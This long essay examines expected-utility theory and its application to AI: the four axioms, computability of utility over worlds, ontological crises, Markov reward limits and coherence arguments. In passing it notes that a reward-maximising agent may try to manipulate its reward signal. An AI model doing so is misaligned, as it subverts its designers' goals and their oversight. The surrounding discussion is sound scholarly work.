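# Problems with describing people and AI systems by utility functions

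## What the framework says and what its theorems prove

A utility function describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the agent doesn't know what an act will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. Economists use this description to explain why people buy insurance, and political scientists use it to study who votes. Many philosophers treat it as the standard for rational choice, and AI researchers have applied it to machines.

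The idea began in 1654, when Blaise Pascal, in letters to his fellow mathematician Pierre Fermat, valued a gamble at the average sum of money it would pay. Money turned out to be the wrong thing to average. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that a person down to a last dollar, who needs it to eat, should not stake it on an even chance of two dollars. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction a person gets from their total wealth, and suggested that this satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the wealth. He used the same curve for everyone. A theory that lets people value things differently needs a way to find each person's numbers, and it is doubtful that people can find them by introspection. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work them out from a person's preferences instead.

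### Preferences, lotteries and four axioms

The theorems start from an agent's preference relation, which specifies, for any two options, whether the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A to B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written A ~ B.

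An outcome is whatever the numbers attach to, such as a week in Bangkok or a year at sea. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. It needs no tickets and no draw. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines moving onto a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy, which amounts to a lottery between a good year and a year of storm damage. If lottery L yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u is the function that gives each outcome its number, then the expected utility of L is

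EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

Thoma assigns 200 to the good year, 20 to the storm-damaged year and 100 to staying at home. The boat's average is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so the sailor goes. But Thoma stipulates these numbers, and a ranking of the outcomes would not determine them. Any three numbers in the right order represent the ranking equally well, and different numbers give different averages.

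Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences over lotteries if those preferences obey four axioms. Below, pA + (1−p)C stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
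- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, changes nothing.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1−p)C.

Independence and continuity are less familiar than the other two. Under independence, a person who prefers apples to oranges should also prefer a 55% chance of an apple and a 45% chance of cholera to a 55% chance of an orange and a 45% chance of cholera (the example is from crazy88's 2013 guide, *Decision Theory FAQ*). The risk of cholera is the same in both gambles, so under the axiom it should not affect the choice.

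Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every risk of it, however small. Many people object that no chance of death is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a good reply, which is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. More generally, defenders of the axioms tend to argue that an agent that violates them is open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent would accept one by one but that would leave it worse off by its own standards.

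### What the theorem proves, and how it yields numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries obey all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every mixture of the lotteries in question, and that it treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final odds. The theorem is true whether or not anyone obeys the axioms, and if an agent violates even one, no such function fits all its preferences.

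The proof also shows how to measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. For a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, we can set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until the traveller is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. If it is 70%, Bangkok has a utility of 0.7, because the gamble is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

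These numbers can determine a choice the traveller has not yet thought about. Suppose a travel agent offers two vouchers. One gives an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. The other gives an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam.

| Voucher | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 |
| 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 |

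The traveller should take the Bangkok–Cardiff voucher, and the axioms explain why the arithmetic works. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, so by independence the gamble can replace Bangkok in the voucher without making it better or worse. The voucher then gives a 50% chance of Cardiff directly and another 35% through the gamble, for a total of 85%, and a 15% chance of Amsterdam. Both vouchers are now gambles on the same two cities, so the traveller should prefer the one with the better chance of Cardiff. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the expected utility of any option is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent considers equally good.

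The values of zero and one for Amsterdam and Cardiff were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok must be 3.8 to stay 70% of the way up. The vouchers then score 4.4 and 4.2, in the same order as before. Any conversion of the form u′ = a·u + b, with a positive, preserves the order because every expected utility goes through the same conversion. No other kind of conversion preserves the order of every gamble. Squaring the original numbers, for example, would keep the three cities in order, with Bangkok at 0.49, but the vouchers would score 0.745 and 0.80, and the traveller would wrongly appear to prefer the second.

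So the numbers measure the relative sizes of gaps. On every permitted scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is seven thirds of the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The numbers don't show whether Cardiff is "twice as good" as anything, since that depends on where zero is set. They also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers could give identical answers to every question above even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other sees it only as the least bad option.

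The vouchers have their probabilities printed on them, but most decisions don't come with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the method to cover these decisions. In one of his examples, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. Savage defined an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Breaking the egg into the omelette, for example, gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Preferences among acts reflect beliefs as well as values, because someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts obey a longer list of axioms behaves as if it had a single set of probabilities and a utility function, and maximised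 expected utility. In Richard Jeffrey's later theory, which assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, an agent's preferences determine its probabilities less precisely.

### Two readings of the numbers

A representation theorem proves that certain agents can be described in a certain way, but leaves open whether anything inside them corresponds to the description. James Dreier (1996) remarks in *Rational preference* that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation, and that its terms "utility" and "preference" have no single clear meaning.

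On the as-if reading, a utility function only summarises choices or preferences. The 0.7 for Bangkok is shorthand for what the traveller would trade, and nothing in the traveller's head needs to have that value. Savage presented his theory this way. On the realist reading, utilities are real states of the agent, usually strengths of desire, that help cause its choices, and preferences are evidence about them. Buchak also describes a position in between, functionalism, on which utilities are psychologically real but are defined partly by their role in preferences.

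The theorems are enough to support the as-if reading but not the realist one. An agent that can be described as maximising expected utility may also fit other descriptions. Buchak cites an example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda of an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who follows a rule other than maximising expected utility, yet whose preferences exactly match those of an expected-utility maximiser. An observer couldn't tell the two apart from any record of their choices. A realist therefore needs some independent reason to think that the agent's desires and beliefs are the ones in the expected-utility description.

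The as-if reading explains very little. If utility is only a measure of preference, and preference is only whatever choice reveals, then citing an agent's utilities cannot identify what caused its choice. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports this objection and another, that utilities of this kind are of limited use for predicting what the agent will do next. This limitation matters a good deal for forecasting an agent's behaviour in situations it has never met.

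The framework can also be read either as a description of how people or machines in fact choose, in which case observed violations count against it, or as a norm for how they ought to choose, in which case a violation may simply be a mistake. Some philosophers have wanted to use it in both ways at once, while inferring people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour on the assumption that people maximise expected utility. Buchak observes that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the norm, which would be of little interest if nobody could fail to meet it. People can also meet the norm without calculating expected utilities. Thoma allows that expected utility could be the right standard for judging choices and still a bad guide to making them, if people calculate badly and do better with rules of thumb.

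### Why "maximise" may be empty advice

For defenders of the as-if reading, such as Dreier, the instruction to maximise expected utility adds nothing to the axioms. Thoma explains that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms already counts as maximising and only has to act on those preferences, while an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function to maximise. The norm therefore requires only consistency, meaning preferences that some utility function fits.

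The philosopher Martin Peterson, quoted by crazy88, gives the example of a forty-year-old woman deciding whether to divorce her husband. An adviser who relies on the theorems will ask her to state her preferences over a large set of risky acts, including divorce, and check that they satisfy the axioms. If they do, she may do whichever she said she preferred, which doesn't help her decide. A realist adviser can offer more by telling her to weigh how strongly she wants each outcome against how likely she thinks it is, but this helps only if she can tell how strong her desires are. The realist must also defend this weighing. One argument, from Richard Pettigrew, is that utility already includes everything the agent cares about, so under uncertainty the agent should go by its best estimate of the utility, and the best estimate of a quantity is its expectation. Someone who cares how widely the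 outcomes are spread will not accept that a single estimate is enough.

Even on the as-if reading, the framework can give advice of a sort, so it is not entirely empty. The traveller with the vouchers was sure about Bangkok and the 70% gamble but had no view about the vouchers. Applying the axioms to the judgement the traveller did have gives an answer about the vouchers, though that answer is only as good as the axioms.

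### How common the framework is in AI research

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, relies heavily on this framework. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) examines 94 papers that treat values as a central concern, chosen from 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite a set of four much-cited papers. Two annotators read each paper against a list of questions. They found that 87% of the papers use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, in their technical method, 82% use preferences to stand in for values, and 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values.

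The 87% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and they popularised a method that fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of outputs and then trains a model to score well on it. Papers that cite them will tend to use the same method, which is why Smart and colleagues call the figure unsurprising. The annotators agreed on this question 84.2% of the time, but a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.365, partly because so few papers were classified the other way. "Utility maximisation" also has a looser meaning here than in von Neumann and Morgenstern, since a laboratory can train a model to maximise a reward without anyone checking whether the people who supplied the preferences, or the finished model, obey the four axioms. Even after a large correction,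 the framework would remain the default in this part of the literature.

Describing a person or a machine by a utility function in the full sense involves three assumptions: that a single function covers every way the world could be, that the agent chooses by maximising the function's expected value (or as if it did), and that the agent's values are separate from its decision procedure, the steps by which it gets from what it believes and wants to an act. The four axioms mostly concern the second assumption. They don't specify the decision procedure, and crazy88 notes that different procedures can recommend different acts from the same utilities, depending on whether they rank an act by what it would cause or by what it would be evidence for. The axioms also take the list of outcomes as given, so somebody first has to decide what goes on that list and in how much detail.

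## What a utility function is defined on

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for any list of outcomes, but some lists are too coarse for their entries to have fixed values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so "I drink lemonade" has no single value. The outcome has to include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and the company too if that matters. This detail creates a problem for Savage's theorem, which needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

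*Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* (2009), by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, takes the demand for detail to its limit and concludes that people attach value to entire ways things might be. People want to have learnt Latin as children, or want there to be trees in two hundred years. The value of one thing can also depend on another. As Robert Aumann pointed out to Savage, the value of a hundred dollars to a man may depend heavily on whether his wife survives a dangerous operation. On that view, a utility function takes a complete world as its input, so we need to know what a world consists of.

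### Utility over physical worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a common view of what a utility function is defined on and calls it reductive utility. In this view, worlds are possible physical configurations of the universe, and a rational agent's utility function gives each world a number. The function is also computable, meaning that a program could work out the number from a description of the world. Demski rejects this view but explains why people hold it.

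The physical picture of worlds appeals to anyone who thinks that everything consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or fields. A full list of facts about the stuff would then settle every other fact, and to have beliefs is to have views about which list is correct. (Demski lets the reductionist add facts about where in the universe the agent is.)

If utility is a function of worlds, an agent can care about things it will never observe, such as the trees in two hundred years. This definition also rules out moral facts beyond the facts about the universe. But if the universe consists of quarks and someone values beauty, their utility function has to include a method for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

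It can seem that a utility function must be computable. If it is a working part of a brain, the brain must be able to run it, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a computable agent to have preferences that no computer could calculate. Demski later conceded that he had made the view he was criticizing more extreme than it needed to be, and had combined three separate disagreements in it. He also reported that another alignment researcher had said something very close to it around 2019.

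### Why a computable function cannot jump

A complete description of a world may be infinitely long. For a utility function to be computable, some program must be able to take the description and a margin of error, print a number within that margin of the true utility, and stop. The program reads only finitely many symbols before it stops. It would print the same number for any other world whose description begins with those symbols, so the true utilities of the two worlds can differ by at most twice the margin. Worlds whose descriptions differ only very far along can therefore differ only very slightly in utility. This property is called continuity, but it is different from the continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities.

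Demski uses a button to show what the requirement rules out. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. If the string begins 0001, a program can read as far as the 1 and print 10. If the string is all zeros, a program might read a thousand of them, print −10 and stop. But it would then also print −10 for a world in which the button is first pressed on day 1,001, and the utility of that world is 10. The same problem arises however many zeros the program reads before stopping, so no program computes this function, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

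A defender of reductive utility may be glad to exclude this preference, because someone who has it loses nothing on any given day by putting off the press until tomorrow, but ends up with −10 by doing so every day. A computable function has to penalise delay. Suppose that a press on day 1 is worth 10 and that each further day halves the distance to −10, so that day 2 is worth 0 and day 3 is worth −5. After n blank days the utility must lie within 20/2ⁿ of −10, so a program can stop reading once that range is small enough for the precision required. But this function describes someone who wants to press early, and the original person did not mind waiting. Preferences that jump are not especially unusual, either. For example, someone has one if they want a peace to last for ever and count any later war as total failure, whenever it comes.

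### Desirability without worlds

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which values propositions such as "it rains on Saturday", does without complete worlds. Each proposition has a desirability, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. For two incompatible propositions A and B,

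Des(A or B) = [P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a walker thinks there is a 30% chance of spending Saturday on the coast in sunshine, which has desirability 10, and a 10% chance of spending it there in rain, which has desirability 2. The desirability of spending Saturday on the coast is then the weighted average (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.4 = 8, which has to fall between 2 and 10. Jeffrey's distinctive axiom, averaging, requires that "A or B" never be better than both A and B or worse than both.

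The rainy Saturday can be split further. If the walker gives 6% to rain with a raincoat (desirability 4) and 4% to rain without one (desirability −1), the average is (0.24 − 0.04) / 0.1 = 2, as before. Such splitting can continue without end. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, assumed that every proposition can be divided into finer ones, if only by how some coin would land. The theorem therefore doesn't need complete worlds, which would be maximally detailed propositions. Even so, philosophers often think of propositions as sets of worlds, and Schwarz reads Jeffrey that way. Jeffrey's agent also doesn't need to rank nonsensical acts like the one with the lemonade, because it ranks only propositions it thinks possible.

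Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. The button example shows the practical difference. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to never pressing the button, 3/8 to pressing it on day 1, and 3/16 to pressing it on day 2, with the probability halving each day after that. As days pass without a press, the agent updates these probabilities.

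| Blank days so far | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/7 | about −1.4 |
| 3 | 3/11 | about −4.5 |

Each line takes a moment's arithmetic, and at no point does the agent have to evaluate the all-zero world. (If it were free to choose, it would press at once, because a press is worth 10.)

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a critical review of the post that this works only for convenient probabilities. Suppose that coin flips write a random computer program, and that the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily generate any finite stretch of such a history. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, and no program can calculate that number, known as Chaitin's constant. An agent with these beliefs can't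 compute the desirability of its situation, whether or not it believes in worlds. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities while the theory of computable ones is still so poorly understood. Her example shows that moving to propositions doesn't make the computation easy in general, but it doesn't show that an agent needs complete worlds.

The version Demski favours is based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them. Utility is then an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps re-estimating, with no function behind it. Demski admits that where delay brings some real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button for ever while always expecting to press it eventually. Kosoy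 thinks Demski has not yet shown that the proposal works.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A utility function that takes worlds as inputs can become undefined when the agent adopts a new theory of what worlds consist of. Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of things and states in an agent's model of its environment. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, which would leave the goal undefined.

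One solution is to define utility on the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

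De Blanc proposes translating states of the new ontology into states of the old one. If U is the utility function on the old ontology and φ is a map from new states to old ones, then U(φ(s)) gives a utility for each new state s. The map may send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. To choose φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an act and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

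He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which agrees with common sense.

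This example is an easy case for the method because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If the goal had been the third of the four squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. The original goal doesn't determine whether standing in the middle square should count as half a success. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models.

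Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) applies the problem to people. Dai starts with a robot whose job is to find loose change around a house. Its goal is defined in terms of coins and furniture, so when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, the utility function can no longer process its inputs and the robot crashes. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* entry raises a worse possibility, that an AI's preferences could change in the transition without anyone noticing until something went wrong.

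Dai suspects that people are in a similar position to the robot. In everyday thinking we treat ourselves, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing, and we treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. In practice, people keep their old model and their values, and use physics only where it helps with prediction. Dai thinks this is clever because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles count as pain, but doubts that it would still work in a future where minds can be copied or merged. There may be no principled way to translate our values into the terms of physics, in which case some nihilism would be justified.

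One commenter replied that our concepts already connect to the world through whatever process produces them, and that composing this process with our judgements gives a function from physical worlds to values. This seems right, and it answers the charge that everyday values aren't about anything real. But it doesn't help with strange cases where the process gives no clear answer, such as how many people there are when someone has a million copies. Another commenter observed that the problem is having too many acceptable translations rather than too few, which fits the example of the corridor's middle square.

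Demski's propositions look promising for the ontology problem, because an agent can value a proposition about tables or people without first reducing it to quarks. In her review, Kosoy agrees that the problem is real but thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. Someone would still have to specify what language the agent's propositions use and how new observations change their desirabilities, then prove that the resulting agent behaves well.

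Kosoy also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, she and Alexander Appel define the utility function on computations, meaning which programs the universe runs and what they output. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant programs would be simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. A new physical theory may change the agent's beliefs about which programs are running, but its utility function still takes the same kind of input. The agent's decision rule differs from ordinary expected utility maximization because its beliefs are sets of probability distributions, and it judges a policy by the worst distribution in the set.

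The theory also puts an odd restriction on values. Roughly, running more computations can never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome. When a reader asked how this could describe people, who can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy said she didn't know, and she has since called the restriction the strongest objection to the theory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does establish her narrower point, that a utility function can still be defined after a change of physics, but no one has shown that the theory fits human values.

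### When the function returns "I don't know"

Even without new physics, a person's values may not cover every case. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai calls this the partial utility function problem. When Dai tries to value a world with an astronomically large number of people, the answer is "I don't know". Expected utility theory has no rule for handling such an answer. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 1% chance of one the agent can't evaluate. Its expected utility is 9.9 plus a hundredth of an unknown number. If the agent is at least sure that the unknown number lies between −100 and 100, the total lies between 8.9 and 10.9, so the act is better than a certain 8, but the agent can't compare it with a certain 10. Without such limits, the agent can't compare the act with any certain outcome of known utility.

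Dai adds that the problem is worse than this, because in unfamiliar situations we may also make confident value judgments that are essentially random. An agent that says "I don't know" at least recognizes where its values stop applying. Defining utility on propositions instead does not solve the problem, since Bolker's theorem also assumes completeness.

### Snapshots and histories

Many models define utility on something much smaller than a world. Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers ten euros to ten apples today and ten apples to ten euros tomorrow. If utility is defined on what a person receives at a given moment, this person's preferences have changed. But perhaps they prefer apples only when they got euros the day before. Then an unchanging ranking of histories explains both choices.

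Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it. It usually uses a Markov reward function, which assigns a number based only on the agent's latest experience, typically its current state and action. The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected sum of these numbers, often with later ones discounted. According to the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

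*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that Markov rewards can't express every task. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always left, right, up or down) better than all the others.

A smaller example shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms and presses either a left or a right button in each. We want it to press different buttons in the two rooms. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right in the first room, and c for left and d for right in the second. Over one round trip, ignoring discounting, the two policies we want earn a + d and b + c, and the two we don't want earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two policies we want can't both earn more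 than both of the others.

Abel and colleagues also built an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. David Abel and Mark Ho's more recent overview, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), restates the main result as holding in every finite environment. This is too strong, because a reward can pick out any set of policies in an environment with one state and two actions.

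These limits apply to snapshots, and adding memory removes many of them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a task in which an agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's position when it reaches the office doesn't show whether it has earned the reward, but its position plus a record of whether it has visited the coffee machine does. A reward machine keeps such records automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that it stores just enough of the past to make the reward Markov again, so that standard training methods work. Ordinary reward machines have finitely many internal states, so they can't handle tasks that need unlimited counting. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) tries to overcome this limit with a richer language.

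Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a Markov reward requires. They begin with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If these obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function on histories exists, and the reward for each new experience can simply be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may take a complete memory of the past. For a reward that depends only on the latest experience, the preferences must obey a fifth axiom, and then

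u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where t is an experience, h is the history that comes after it, r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. It follows that putting the same experience in front of two histories can shrink the difference between their utilities, or leave it alone, but can never reverse it.

Schwarz had already described a preference that breaks this rule when arguing against a similar axiom from economics. Someone may prefer a glass of wine to a glass of water before bed, but prefer the water after a bottle of vodka. This is not irrational, and a utility function on whole histories can easily represent it. The fifth axiom is a condition for keeping rewards simple and a poor candidate for a rule of rationality. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms,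 and should ask whether the goal ought to obey them.

Using several rewards at once can also express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that some combination of them can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that the extra range comes from violating at least one of the axioms. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and notes, as a problem for alignment, that many methods for learning a reward from data assume the target is Markov. If people's values depend on history, the Markov reward these methods are meant to learn doesn't exist.

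### How much freedom histories allow

Utility functions on whole histories avoid these limits, but they bring back the problem of the button. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Their version can pursue almost any utility function on histories of acts and observations, without needing a reward signal. Their guarantee that a best policy exists requires the function to be continuous, in the same sense as before.

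If a utility function is discontinuous, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button on day t, and nothing if it never does. Pressing on day 2 is worth 0.5, on day 10 0.9, and on day 100 0.99. Whatever day the agent chooses, the next would be better, so no policy is best. Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. The utility function for Demski's button is also discontinuous, yet no policy does better than pressing it today. Continuity matters in economic models as well. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives period-by-period utilities for people whose preferences depend on their entire past. The derivation requires a continuity axiom over whole life paths that is stronger than the usual one.

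Wyeth and Hutter also have to decide how to treat histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict the agent's observations up to a point and then output nothing more. Researchers have usually interpreted this as the agent's death, which requires the utility function to assign values to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance of what comes next. They then explore a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst continuation.

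The choice can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, an agent can safely collect a reward of 1 at every step, or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance each time that the history stops before the agent receives it. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If stopping means death and no further reward, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. But if stopping means the agent doesn't know what follows, and the smallest possible reward is 1, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

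## Whether an agent must be able to rank every pair of options

Dai's "I don't know" about worlds with astronomically many people violates completeness, the axiom that an agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. The main reason to expect capable agents to obey the axioms anyway is that violations can cost them money. This is easiest to see with transitivity, another axiom.

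Suppose someone prefers a banana to an apple, a pear to a banana, and an apple to a pear, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If they start with an apple, after three swaps they have the apple back and three pennies fewer. Nothing in their preferences stops them from repeating the cycle, and a hundred rounds cost three dollars. This is the simplest money pump. Someone with preferences like these can lose money even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of someone who would rather be in San Francisco than San Jose, in Oakland than San Francisco, and in San Jose than Oakland, and who will therefore waste a lot of money on taxis.

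### From money pumps to predictions about AI

Omohundro and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned money pumps into a prediction about machines. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Yudkowsky argued that many different theorems all pick out expected utility as the pattern left over once an agent stops defeating its own purposes. This is the coherence argument, and the philosopher Adam Bales states its core as two premises:

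- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.

If both are true, advanced AI will obey the axioms, and by the representation theorem it will behave as if maximising expected utility. (Whether that would tell us anything about its behaviour is a further question, since a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour at all.)

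Bales rejects both premises. Exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. Avoidance is more plausible. Developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all push AI to become more capable, and an agent that others can drain of money seems less capable than one they can't. But Bales points out that company boards are under heavy competitive pressure too, and many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Since companies keep voting, either circular preferences rarely harm them or voting has benefits that make up for the harm.

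Obeying the axioms also protects an agent from only one kind of exploitation. Fraudsters rely on false information and harsh employers on bargaining power, and both methods work on victims with coherent preferences. Making an AI's preferences coherent also takes effort that could instead go into teaching it about financial markets. If the AI describes the world in fine detail, no feasible amount of computation would let it always choose exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. Bales settles on a weaker claim, that development will push AI towards approximating such a maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it.

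This weaker claim seems right for circular preferences, because people would soon stop using a system that, during ordinary work, kept paying to return to where it started. It is much less clear that incomplete preferences make an agent lose anything. This matters because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which contains the most careful set of money pumps, assumes completeness when arguing for the other three axioms.

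### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes the usual defence, that "people, in the end, make choices". On this view, someone who reliably picks one option prefers it, and someone who sometimes picks one and sometimes the other must be indifferent.

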